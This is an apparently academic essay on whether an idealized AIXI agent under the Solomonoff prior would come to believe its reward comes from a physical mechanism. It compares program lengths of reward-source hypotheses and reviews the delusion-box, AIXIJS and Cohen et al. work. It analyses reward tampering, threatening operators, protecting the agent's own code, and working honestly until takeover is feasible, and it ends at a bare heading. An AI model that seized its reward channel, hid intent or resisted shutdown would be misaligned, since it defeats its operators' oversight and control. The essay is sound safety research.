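# Simplicity of Reward-Source Hypotheses under the Solomonoff Prior

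## The universal prior, the AIXI agent and hypotheses about where reward comes from

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, assigns a probability to every explanation that a computer program can express. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so shorter programs get more. Ray Solomonoff introduced the prior in 1964 as a general answer to the problem of induction, which is how to predict the next observation from earlier ones without knowing what sort of process produces them. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter used it in an agent he named AIXI. The agent receives a stream of observations and numerical rewards, considers every computable explanation of it, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

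Nobody can build AIXI, because its definition requires more computation than any machine could perform, but it serves as a theoretical ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but acknowledges that it is far from the systems engineers train.

People who train an agent by reward send it reward when it does a task well. But the reward reaches the agent through physical equipment, and an agent that understood the equipment might take control of whatever produces its reward and then protect that control. Writers on AI safety have used AIXI to study this possibility, here called reward seizure. Whether AIXI would seize its reward seems to depend on what it comes to believe about the reward's source, and those beliefs depend on the lengths of programs.

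### Program length and prior weight

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the definition for a string of bits $x$ as

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

where $p$ ranges over programs, $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$, and $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program whatever. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a few words describe it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself, and the program has to spell it out bit by bit. Swapping one universal machine for another changes every length by at most a constant. No algorithm computes $K$ exactly: a search can turn up ever shorter programs for $x$, but in general it cannot establish that none shorter remains.

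If we choose each bit of a program for the universal machine by tossing a fair coin, the probability of getting a particular program of length $\ell$ is $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior of a string $x$ is the probability that a program chosen this way produces output beginning with $x$, which is the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over all programs $p$ that do so. The shortest of these programs contributes the largest single term.

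Suppose that two programs, A and B, both reproduce everything observed so far. A is 100 bits long and B is 110, so their prior weights are $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-110}$. Only the ratio of these weights matters, and it is $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. If these were the only candidates left, A would have about 99.9 percent of the probability and B about 0.1 percent. More data that both programs predict correctly would not change those shares. An observation that contradicts A but not B would rule out A and raise B's probability to 100 percent.

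Evidence can also arrive gradually. Suppose program A is ten bits shorter than program B, but A assigns probability one half to each new bit of data while B predicts every bit correctly with probability one. Each observed bit halves A's lead, so the two are level after ten bits. In any such comparison, a hypothesis makes up for one extra bit of program length by assigning twice the probability to the data.

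Solomonoff's main theorem shows that if the data come from some computable probability distribution $\mu$, the prior's predictions converge on the true probabilities. The expected total of the squared errors over an infinite run stays below about $0.35 \cdot K(\mu)$, give or take a constant, or roughly 350 for a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe. The theorem covers only predictions of data that do arrive, so it does not determine which of several programs produced the data when all of them make the same predictions.

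### AIXI

An agent acts as well as watches, so its hypotheses need an input. AIXI's interaction with the world runs in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. A world-model is one hypothesis in AIXI's class: a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

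$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ is a program that serves as a world-model, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its prior weight. The last sum covers every $q$ that outputs exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ when the universal machine $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The part of that sequence before cycle $k$ is the agent's actual history, and the agent learns only by eliminating programs that contradict it. The part from $k$ onward is one possible future, and the bracket $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward in that future, up to the end of the agent's lifetime at cycle $m$. The sums over $o$ and $r$ average across possible futures, each later "max" selects the best action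 at that cycle, and "arg max" selects the current action $a_k$ with the highest resulting value. Maximizing and averaging alternate because the agent will see each observation and reward before choosing its next action.

The formula uses deterministic programs and represents noisy environments as mixtures of them. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) uses probabilistic world-models directly and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. A world-model $\nu$ starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$. After a history $h$, its weight is $w(\nu)$ times the probability of $h$ under $\nu$, divided by the sum of the same product over all world-models.

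Suppose AIXI has two world-models left, A with probability 8/9 and B with probability 1/9, a difference of three bits. In each cycle it can choose action $x$, which gives a reward of 0.5 under both models, or action $y$, which gives 0 if A is right and 1 if B is right. With one cycle left, $y$ has an expected reward of about 0.11, so AIXI takes $x$. With many cycles left, trying $y$ once might show that B is right, and AIXI could then get a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle. Trying $y$ has the higher expected total reward when more than eight cycles remain. AIXI has no separate drive to explore. As Genewein and colleagues point out, it explores if and only if it expects exploring to increase its total reward.

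If AIXI keeps to $x$, it never finds out whether B was right. More generally, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes AIXI as learning on-policy, meaning that it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take. Its beliefs about untried actions can keep reflecting the prior for as long as it lives.

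AIXI is optimal on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but it is not necessarily the best agent in each one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen prior, it may never converge to acting well. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI in its standard form is not even limit-computable, which means that no algorithm can converge on its choices by running for longer and longer. An algorithm can do this for an agent that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. The same paper points out that a Bayesian agent generally works well only if the truth is among its hypotheses, and that this is a weak assumption for AIXI because its class of hypotheses is so large. The class includes every computable hypothesis about where reward comes from, so the only open question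 is how much weight each one gets.

AIXI is defined as separate from its environment. It sends actions to the environment and receives percepts from it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, object that real agents are part of the world they act on and can affect their own components. ("Wireheading" usually means an agent corrupting its own reward signal.) But AIXI's separation does not protect its reward from corruption, because a world-model may include a computer, a cable and a memory chip, and may output whatever number the chip holds as the reward.

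### The reward chain

Suppose an agent translates documents. An operator reads each translation and presses a key marked 1 if she judges it good, or a key marked 0 otherwise. A signal travels down a cable to a computer, which writes the number into a memory cell. The agent reads the number from the cell as its reward.

Both ends of this chain appear in the literature. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI's model class must contain models for the hypothesis "I receive reward according to which key is pressed on a certain computer". Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning agent whose reward is stored at a memory address that the agent could find and edit. Each link in the chain gives a different hypothesis, in which reward depends on the quality of the translation, the operator's opinion of it, the key pressed, the signal, or the stored number. A reward-source hypothesis is a world-model considered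 in terms of what it makes reward depend on, and three kinds matter.

- On an **intended-task hypothesis**, reward follows success at the designers' task, even if someone interferes with the mechanism. Here that means a good translation.
- On a **mechanism hypothesis**, reward follows a physical event that the agent could bring about itself, such as the key press or the number in the cell.
- On an **untouched-operator hypothesis**, reward is what the operator would give if the agent had not interfered with her or her equipment.

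The table gives the reward that each would predict in a handful of situations, with two versions of the mechanism hypothesis.

| Situation | Intended task | Untouched operator | Mechanism: key | Mechanism: memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation, no interference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad translation, operator notices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad translation, operator misses the errors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
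| Bad translation, agent presses key 1 itself or threatens the operator into pressing it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad translation, agent overwrites the cell with a 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns are identical in the top two rows, which make up an ordinary working history. A thousand more days of honest translation would not distinguish the hypotheses, so their relative weights would still be set by the lengths of their programs. The third row is a partial exception. If the operator sometimes makes mistakes, those mistakes are evidence against the intended-task hypothesis even without tampering, and only a longer version that allows for them survives. The untouched-operator hypothesis needs no such addition because it already reproduces her errors along with her good judgements. It differs from the mechanism hypotheses only in the last two rows, which describe things the agent has not yet done.

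Cohen and colleagues treat world-models as black boxes, because a program that predicts well need not contain anything a person would recognize as an operator or a key. Which kind of world-model a program is depends on its output across all possible sequences of actions, including those that involve tampering.

The ambiguity arises even without an operator. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a simpler case in which a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera shows this number to the agent. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera captured. To find out which one reward will follow, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the box. It will then see the number on the paper, receive that number as its reward,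 and give up the idea that reward tracks the box.

### Two readings of reward

Whether the paper settles the matter depends on what reward is supposed to be, and the literature sometimes conflates two ideas of it.

On one reading, reward is the quantity that the agent maximizes. Hutter's 2003 account says that the agent's goal is to maximize received rewards, and that this suits its designers because humans will eventually be the environment and will reward what they think is good. Under this quantity reading, a hypothesis about the cause of reward is an ordinary factual claim. If the agent pressed key 1, a 1 would arrive, whatever the translation was like. The intended-task and untouched-operator hypotheses are then false about what tampering would bring, and the mechanism hypothesis is true, or nearly true. (Strictly, even the key hypothesis fails if someone cuts the cable; only the number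 that the agent finally reads is beyond dispute.) Cohen and colleagues rely on this reading when they argue that the key-press hypothesis, being true, will likely come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. But a true hypothesis gains weight over its rivals only if it predicts better or is shorter, and on an untampered history it predicts no better.

On the other reading, reward is evidence about a goal that lies elsewhere in the world, as an exam mark is evidence about the answers. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) formalizes this reading. A principal has a true utility function $u^*$, which assigns a value to each state of the world $s$. The principal looks at the state and emits an inner reward $\check{r} = u^*(s)$. The agent sees only the observed reward $r = d_s(\check{r})$, where $d_s$ is whatever the state of the equipment does to the inner reward.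 If the equipment is untouched, $d_s$ changes nothing. If the agent has fixed its sensor to report 1, $d_s$ turns every inner reward into 1. An agent of this kind tries to learn $u^*$ from $r$ and then to bring about states that $u^*$ values.

Everitt and Hutter show that an agent can still have an incentive to tamper with its reward when it treats reward as evidence about the true utility function. In their simplest version, the agent takes an observed reward of 1 in some state as proof that the true utility of that state is 1. Its expected utility given $r$ is then just $r$, so it ranks actions exactly as a plain reward maximizer would. They therefore add a constraint that forbids any action that would make the agent's beliefs about which reward it will observe in a state disagree with its beliefs about which reward the true utility function would assign to that state. For example, suppose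 a chess agent has rewards for a win, a loss and a draw, but does not know which positions count as wins. If it rigs its sensor, it can be almost certain of observing a 1, but it gives only a one-in-three chance that the position deserves a 1, so the constraint forbids rigging the sensor. Under this constraint, the observed reward disappears from what the agent maximizes, which removes the incentive to tamper. Everitt and Hutter leave open how a designer would reliably specify matching beliefs.

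*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) also treats an agent's observations as evidence about its goal, but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to. When people send a large reward to signal that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that. In the example of the box and the camera, the sheet of paper is a fair experiment with a clear result if the agent cares only about the number it receives. If the agent instead takes the number as a report on the state of the world, the sheet only blocks the camera, and the reading gives no information about what the box was measuring.

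Many texts switch between the two readings harmlessly, because their purposes do not require choosing one. Genewein and colleagues describe reward both as a signal that gives partial information about the task and as the quantity whose expected total AIXI maximizes. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes reward as feedback on how well the agent is doing and, a few lines later, gives the goal as maximizing cumulative reward. The distinction does matter for the simplicity of reward-source hypotheses. The argument "the mechanism hypothesis is true, so it will win" relies on the quantity reading, while "nothing can refute the mechanism hypothesis" relies on the evidence reading, so the premises of one cannot be used to support the other. AIXI itself falls under the quantity reading, since the bracket in its formula contains only the sum of the rewards $r_k$ to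 $r_m$. Some variants have other goals. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, extends the agent from rewards to a wide class of utility functions.

Hutter has given more than one answer to what AIXI would do about its reward. In 2012 he thought that it would probably not hack its reward system, because an agent that drugs itself soon dies and collects little reward afterwards. In the same list of open questions, he raised the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward. The argument from early death counts against careless tampering but has little force against reward seizure, which includes protecting the source of reward for as long as possible. By 2021 Hutter and his co-authors were arguing that once the key-press hypothesis dominates AIXI's beliefs, AIXI would find and follow a course of action that let it take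 over and set its own reward to the maximum, if one existed.

Given those conditions, the conclusion follows from the formula. The weak point is the earlier claim that the key-press hypothesis will come to dominate. The agent's ordinary experience fits rival hypotheses just as well, so their relative weights depend on the prior. The first question to settle is therefore which reward-source hypotheses have the shorter programs. How much the answer matters is a separate question, because AIXI multiplies each possible reward by its probability, and a hypothesis can affect the agent's choices without holding most of the weight.

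## The case that the physical reward mechanism wins

The first formal papers on reward seizure worked out, without comparing program lengths, what an agent would do if it already knew it could seize its reward. The argument that AIXI would come to believe it could do so came later.

In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey (2011) began with I. J. Good's prediction that very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves, after which people's welfare would depend on the machines' goals. Dewey argued that reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, can only define agents whose real-world goal is to maximize expected reward. Because people have other goals, he concluded that such agents would often act against people's goals. He proposed using a value learner instead, an agent that does not initially know its utility function and tries to learn and maximize it.

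Dewey's premise about goals holds for AIXI by definition. But a reward maximizer comes into conflict with its designers only if it expects more reward from something other than its job. If the translation agent were certain that only good translations earn reward, it would keep translating. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

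### An agent that can overwrite its inputs

Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau modeled the worry in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They divide the world into an inner environment, which produces observations and rewards, and a "delusion box", which these pass through on their way to the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a small program that the box applies to the observations and rewards. This program initially changes nothing, but an agent patterned on AIXI can replace it at any time with one that sets every reward to 1, the maximum.

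Whether the agent does so depends on how strongly it believes in the box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, because even in a world without a box the agent can't get more than 1. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than the point at which

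$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work switches by the time $P$ passes two thirds. An agent that expects 0.9 switches by about 91 percent. These are upper limits because the calculation assumes that honest work earns a perfect reward in every world without a box, so the actual switch can come much earlier.

In the translation example, $P$ corresponds to the weight on the memory-cell hypothesis and others like it, under which overwriting the signal changes the reward. Ring and Orseau do not derive this weight. They note that the agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, and they assume that it has explored enough to make $P$ as high as the argument needs. A comparison of program lengths would have to establish that $P$ is this high.

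They gave three other kinds of agent the same choice. An agent with a fixed goal defined by its observations would use the box, and so would one that tries to predict its inputs correctly. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from a signal it has written itself. Unlike the other two agents that would use the box, the reward agent needs to overwrite only its reward. It can therefore leave its observations intact and keep a clear view of the world, which matters for reward seizure.

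In the second half of the paper, the environment can now rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case where the code either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that repeats one action and sets the box's output to zero. An optimal reward agent that knows its environment gets a reward of 1 in exactly those cycles in which its code has survived. Its utility is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, and the two behave identically. This is close to full reward seizure, since an agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum has only that arrangement left to protect. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments" and claim less rigor for them than for theorems.

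Aslanides (2016) built a small working example of the first half of this argument. The program, *AIXIJS*, runs simplified variants of AIXI in grid mazes in a web browser. The agent normally searches for a tile that dispenses reward. Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors, after which every reward reads as the largest integer the programming language handles safely, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead. It explores normally until the special tile is within six steps, then stops searching and goes straight to it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the same reward.

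The demonstration confirms that a reward maximizer with this option takes it, which Aslanides himself calls rational almost by definition. It does not support the earlier steps of the argument. Aslanides put the tile into the maze by hand, and the agent headed for it before ever standing on it, so the agent's models must already have predicted a high reward there. In the thesis's standard maze, the candidate models differ only in where the dispenser is, and the agent starts with equal confidence in each. If the tampering maze followed the same pattern, program length did not affect the result.

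### What truth guarantees

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues tried to show that AIXI would form the missing belief. They argued that the key-press hypothesis will probably come to dominate because it is true. The argument is only a few sentences in the introduction, where it motivates the design of a different agent, which is confined to a sealed room with its operator. The paper proves theorems about that agent, but not about AIXI's belief in the key.

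If the world is computable, AIXI's class of models does contain the key-press hypothesis, but the step from "true" to "dominant" is weak. Cohen and colleagues call a world-model true if observations and rewards do in fact come from the probability distribution it describes. Take the key hypothesis $M$ and a rival $R$, with program lengths $\ell(M)$ and $\ell(R)$. After a history $h$, the ratio of their weights is

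$$\frac{w(M \mid h)}{w(R \mid h)} = 2^{\,\ell(R) - \ell(M)} \cdot \frac{P_M(h)}{P_R(h)}$$

Truth can help $M$ only through the last fraction in this equation, which compares how well the two hypotheses predicted what happened. If the agent has never tampered and $R$ differs from $M$ only in its predictions about tampering, the fraction equals 1, and the ratio depends only on program length.

The true hypothesis is still unlikely to lose nearly all of its initial weight. In a noisy world, a false hypothesis may by chance predict better than the true one for a while, but for any number $c$, the probability that the true hypothesis ever falls below $1/c$ of its initial weight is at most $1/c$. It therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of never dropping below a twentieth of that weight. This protects it from elimination, but a hypothesis that started with a tiny weight can keep a tiny weight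 forever, as long as its rivals go on predicting the same data.

Michael Cohen, the lead author, gives an example of a false hypothesis that would dominate. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he considers an agent that only plays chess. The simplest account of its experience is that the world is a chess board and that winning brings reward. In the true account, a computer on a planet simulates a chess game, and the reward arrives when the computer evaluates the game as won. Cohen thinks the true account is so much more complex that a rational agent would spend no time on it. It is also hard to see how the agent would test it, since pawn moves are a poor way to send messages to the people watching.

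So the 2021 argument cannot hold for every agent AIXI might be, in every setting. To apply it to the translation agent, one needs either a reason to think the mechanism hypothesis is short in that setting or an event that it predicts better than its rivals do. Cohen's later work offers some of both.

### The message and what it refers to

In their 2022 article, Cohen and colleagues write that the agent cannot separate the message from what it refers to, and they call this a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal". In the translation example, the keypress is the message and the good translation is what it refers to. The agent learns of the operator's satisfaction only through the message, so each 1 supports "she liked the translation" and "she liked sending the 1" equally. That is why, according to Cohen and colleagues, no observation can refute the second idea.

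Correcting the agent does not remove the ambiguity, because the correction is another message that is ambiguous in the same way. In the Hear This Idea interview, one of the hosts proposes correcting the agent with examples. With the magic box and the camera, the designers could hold a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera a few times during training, and mark those rewards as false. Cohen replies that the marking must reach the agent somehow, say by a button that means "this reward does not count". The mechanism hypothesis then becomes "reward is the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button". When someone presses it, the hypothesis can predict any number, since the agent gets no valid reward then to contradict it.

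But the revised hypothesis is slightly longer than the original, and the intended one has not changed. Cohen acknowledges this and suggests that with enough such moves, designers might make the mechanism hypothesis so much more complex than the intended one that the agent never entertains it. He would like people to find out whether that is reasonable. The button reply therefore shows that such corrections can't refute the mechanism hypothesis, though they might make it improbable.

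Other hypotheses are as irrefutable as the mechanism hypothesis. An agent that treats reward as evidence about a goal could hypothesize that the operator wants good translations and that a 1 the agent forges is no evidence of what she wants. No observation can refute this hypothesis either, because it also predicts that forged rewards will arrive and treats them as uninformative. Two hypotheses that fit all possible data equally well keep the ratio of weights that the prior gave them. The ambiguity argument therefore shows that the agent could conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied the operator, and the 2022 abstract claims no more than this when it says "may". Predicting that the agent will reach that conclusion requires an assumption about the prior.

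### Cohen's assumption about bias

The assumption is that the agent has no large built-in bias against the mechanism hypothesis. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen explains it with two models. In the "distal" model, an intended-task hypothesis, reward equals the number on the magic box, and in the "proximal" model, a mechanism hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen assumes that the agent will not find the distal model vastly more plausible before it has any evidence. He doesn't claim that it will find the proximal one more plausible.

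In the 2021 argument, the mechanism hypothesis became dominant because it was true, with no explanation of how this would happen. Here the two hypotheses only need to start with roughly comparable probabilities. An agent that plans rationally will then want to find out which is right, and it will run a test if there is an easy one, such as putting a sheet of paper between the box and the camera. For an agent that simply maximizes the number it receives, the distal model fails the test and the mechanism hypothesis, which is true, becomes dominant.

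Cohen mentions an agent that shouldn't bother testing the two hypotheses, because it thinks one is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. Odds of a billion to one correspond to a difference in program length of about 30 bits, which is less than a line of text takes up in most encodings. An agent that cares about rewards further into the future has more to gain from testing, so it would test even at longer odds.

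Cohen's main defence is that mechanism hypotheses add little complexity for agents with rich experience. The chess player would have to add a whole planet to its model to include the computer. But an agent whose work requires it to understand computers, cameras and the rest of the world's infrastructure already has these in its model, so the hypothesis that reward comes from the camera makes that model only slightly more complex.

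Cohen also argues that most economically useful work happens in the real world or depends on it. Today people can isolate a small artificial problem whose solution is valuable outside it, as the designers of AlphaFold did with protein folding, and an agent confined to such a problem may well never learn about the physical reward mechanism. But a very advanced agent could find and solve such problems by itself, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one. Cohen also expects developers to give many agents a pretrained world model that already includes the computers and cameras. AIXI starts without one, but over a long enough life its data can make up for the lack, because a program that predicts the documents in a translator's inbox well probably has to model the world in which people wrote them.

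Cohen also argues by analogy with dogmatism. A mind that dismisses reasonable hypotheses without evidence tends to be bad at many things, so a highly competent agent is unlikely to dismiss the mechanism hypothesis. This argument seems weaker. A bias against that hypothesis doesn't hurt the agent's performance on any task it does honestly, because the rival hypothesis predicts those rewards just as well. And AIXI's prior depends on program lengths on the universal machine, not on a process that selects for competence, so the mechanism hypothesis gets a high prior only if its program is short.

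Cohen does not treat the assumption as certain. For very advanced agents whose builders make no attempt to avoid the problem, he gave a 25 percent chance that it fails in at least 35 percent of cases, and a 3 percent chance that it fails in at least 90 percent. He meant these figures to be biased toward optimism, so he presumably thought the assumption was less likely to fail than they suggest. The figures concern agents that people might build, and nobody has derived them from the universal prior.

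### Physics, a locator and an exception

For AIXI, the claim that a rich world-model makes the mechanism easy to specify is a claim about program length. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as giving exponentially more weight to simpler environments and simpler reward functions. In AIXI's formula, a single program outputs both observations and rewards, so a reward rule can use anything the program already computes to predict observations, and only the length the rule adds to the program counts toward its complexity.

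Suppose the translation agent has seen so much of the world that every remaining candidate program simulates the office, the operator and the computer in physical detail. Call this shared part $W$. It may be extremely long, but every program contains it, so its length cancels out when the programs are compared.

A mechanism program consists of $W$, a locator that picks out one memory cell in the simulated computer, and an instruction to output that cell's contents as the reward. The locator may be short. To predict observations, the program already has to find where the agent's camera images or documents arrive in the simulated world. The reward enters the same computer, so its address might be the next number after the address of the observations.

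Now take a program on which reward stays tied to the operator's real opinion after someone cuts the wire. One way to write it is to start from the mechanism program and add an exception. The program reads the cell as before, but it also checks whether the agent has interfered with the operator or her equipment, and if so it computes what she would have given otherwise. The lengths are then

$$\ell(\text{mechanism}) = \ell(W) + \ell(\text{locator})$$

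$$\ell(\text{exception}) = \ell(W) + \ell(\text{locator}) + \ell(\text{check}) + \ell(\text{replacement})$$

The second program is longer by the last two terms, which do not improve its predictions on an untampered history. The check looks especially hard to specify because "interference" is not a physical quantity that $W$ already represents. The agent's ordinary translations also influence which key the operator presses, so the check has to distinguish this permitted influence from bribes, threats and cut cables.

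The exception argument is a good one against rivals that start from the memory cell. It is weaker against a program that reads reward from an earlier link in the chain and never mentions the cell. The rule "reward is the operator's opinion", for example, needs no exception for when the wire is cut. That rule also needs a locator, in this case for a state of the operator's brain, and the exception argument doesn't show whether this locator is longer than the one for the cell.

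Rules that point to an earlier link make wrong predictions when equipment breaks. Suppose the 1 key sticks and the agent gets a 1 for a translation that the operator hated. The rule about her opinion predicted a 0, so it remains possible only if it allows for errors. If it allows one error in a thousand rewards, each error lowers its weight by a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits, relative to any hypothesis that predicted the sticking. A mechanism program that failed to predict the fault loses about as much, so the mechanism's advantage depends on how well the agent's observations foreshadow breakdowns. A few foreseeable faults could outweigh a considerable difference in locator length.

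The untouched-operator hypothesis still fits the stuck-key case if it treats faults that the agent did not cause as part of what the operator and her equipment would have produced anyway. But it must then include the equipment and all its faults, which makes it much like the mechanism program with an exception for the agent's interference. The exception argument works best against this kind of rival.

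The case for the physical mechanism also doesn't depend on which link in the chain is the source of reward. The key hypothesis and the memory-cell hypothesis give different predictions about whether overwriting the cell would produce reward, and other versions place the source in the signal in the cable or the software that handles it. If an agent controlled the whole chain, it could press the key, send the signal and set the cell. All these versions would then predict a reward of 1, so their weights would add together when the agent evaluated that plan.

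All of this assumes that the programs contain $W$. AIXI's models are black boxes, and a short program might predict the agent's documents and rewards without simulating an office, just as the chess program makes its predictions without simulating a planet. Cohen argues that useful agents will need a detailed model of the world, which is plausible for a translator with a long and varied history. But this is an empirical guess about which data the agent gets, and the definition of the universal prior does not guarantee it.

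### Actions the agent has not tried

Suppose that AIXI predicts its rewards very well, anticipating the operator's moods, her blind spots and the occasional stuck key. Because AIXI learns on-policy, this success does not imply that the mechanism hypothesis dominates its beliefs, or that it expects a reward of 1 if it presses the key itself.

A variant of the key program could add one clause, "if the agent ever presses a key, reward is 0 from then on". Both programs predict every honest day perfectly. If the clause adds 40 bits, the variant keeps about a trillionth of the original's weight for as long as the agent leaves the keys alone, and AIXI is nearly certain that pressing a key would produce reward. The original's dominance extends to this untried action only because the clause makes the variant longer. On a universal machine where the variant was the shorter program, AIXI would be nearly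 certain after the same honest days that pressing a key would end its reward, and it would have no reason to test this by pressing one.

Aslanides also demonstrates this with a Bayesian agent, given a prior on which the adjacent squares were very probably traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, but only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. There were no traps, but it stayed in the corner for the whole run because it expected to lose too many points by stepping onto an adjacent square, the only way to correct its belief. Ring and Orseau describe a similar case for their survival agent. Once it gives enough weight to the possibility that a certain action will temporarily delete its program, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the environment later became harmless.

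Both examples are constructed, and Aslanides chose his prior to make the agent fail. They show that no amount of ordinary experience can be relied on to remove an agent's fears of this kind, but not that an agent using the universal prior on an ordinary machine would have such fears about keys and memory cells.

Operators might try to instil the fear deliberately by watching the agent closely while it is still weak and punishing each clumsy attempt at tampering with a long run of zeros. The untouched-operator hypothesis is consistent with these zeros if the operators would have given them anyway, perhaps because the agent was neglecting its translations. But the mechanism hypothesis predicts them too, since an operator who catches the agent at the keyboard will take back control and press 0. On that hypothesis, the agent learns from the punishment that tampering fails when people can reverse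 it.

Cohen makes the same point in the Hear This Idea interview when a host suggests that an agent could hack its own memory and stop there. An agent that believed its reward came from the memory cell would also predict that people would shut it down the day after such a hack. A long-term reward maximizer would therefore prefer a plan that secured the mechanism permanently. It would keep adding protection as long as that helped, even if it only cut the chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. Until such a plan became available, an agent that believed the mechanism hypothesis would have good reason to translate honestly, and its operators could not tell it from one that believed reward came only from the work.

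## The case that hypotheses tied to the intended task can compete

The case for the physical mechanism depends on the assumption that every surviving program contains $W$, a detailed simulation of the world. Early on, an agent has too little data to need such a simulation, and a program that doesn't simulate the keyboard can't tie reward to a key. A hypothesis tied to the task may well be the shortest then.

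### World-models without electronics

Suppose the chess-playing agent sees only the board and its opponent is fixed and deterministic. A short program that predicts the agent's experience contains the rules of chess, the opponent's method of choosing moves, and a rule that checkmate brings a reward of 1. This program needs no exception for tampering because it leaves out the equipment an agent could tamper with. Its only inputs are moves, so it predicts no reward for a sequence of moves that corrupts the computer's memory unless that sequence also wins the game.

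This saving lasts only while the missing detail would not improve the predictions. Let $C$ be a coarse program of this kind and $M$ a longer one that models the physical world and takes reward from the memory cell. Suppose $M$ predicts each day's observations and rewards better by $d$ bits on average, meaning that it typically gives them $2^d$ times the probability. Then $M$ draws level with $C$ after $T$ days, where

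$$T = \frac{\ell(M) - \ell(C)}{d}$$

Suppose $M$ is 500,000 bits longer than $C$. If the translation agent receives only a few plain documents a day, a model of the people who write them might save 100 bits a day, so the coarse program would stay ahead for 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. If the agent also has a camera, a model of rooms, light and people might save 100,000 bits a day, so the coarse program would stay ahead for only five days. For the chess agent, $d$ is zero because $C$ already predicts everything, so the coarse program stays ahead forever.

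Observations matter more here than rewards. AIXI's world-models have to output both, so a program that predicts rewards perfectly from the quality of the translations still loses if it predicts camera images badly.

The coarse-model argument is also narrower than it appears, because a coarse model can still include a key. A program can predict that a woman reads the documents, presses a key and goes home at six without modeling any transistors. A rough model of her, her desk and her keyboard is far shorter than a physical simulation of the office, and the key hypothesis fits into it easily. The argument therefore helps the intended-task hypothesis only where the agent's data can be predicted without modeling a keyboard or anyone who uses it.

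*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents this transition as a growth in understanding. A simple agent may associate high reward with actions that satisfy human goals. A smarter one that understands its own implementation may notice that each time it succeeded, a high value also went into a particular memory location. This is plausible for agents that people train, but AIXI has unlimited computation from the start, and only its data changes over its life. As long as every success came with a high value in memory, the memory location explains past rewards no better than the coarse rule does. The mechanism hypothesis gains on the coarse rule only because the agent's other observations already require its programs to include the physical detail.

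The same detail is then available to the intended-task hypothesis. A program can use $W$ to predict observations and a task-level rule to predict rewards:

$$\ell(\text{task}) = \ell(W) + \ell(\text{task rule})$$

A program that bases reward on translation quality may not need a locator, because it already has the source document as an observation and the translation as an action, and doesn't have to search the simulated world for them. But its task rule would be longer than the one for chess, where checkmate has a compact definition. A rule for translation quality would have to contain much of two languages or get that knowledge from a simulated person, and the program would then need a locator to find that person. The rule must also account for the operator's mistakes.

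Once the coarse model loses its advantage, the comparison is between a task rule and a locator, so the mechanism hypothesis does not automatically win. The task rule does best where success is easy to define from the agent's own inputs and outputs.

### The benign world-model

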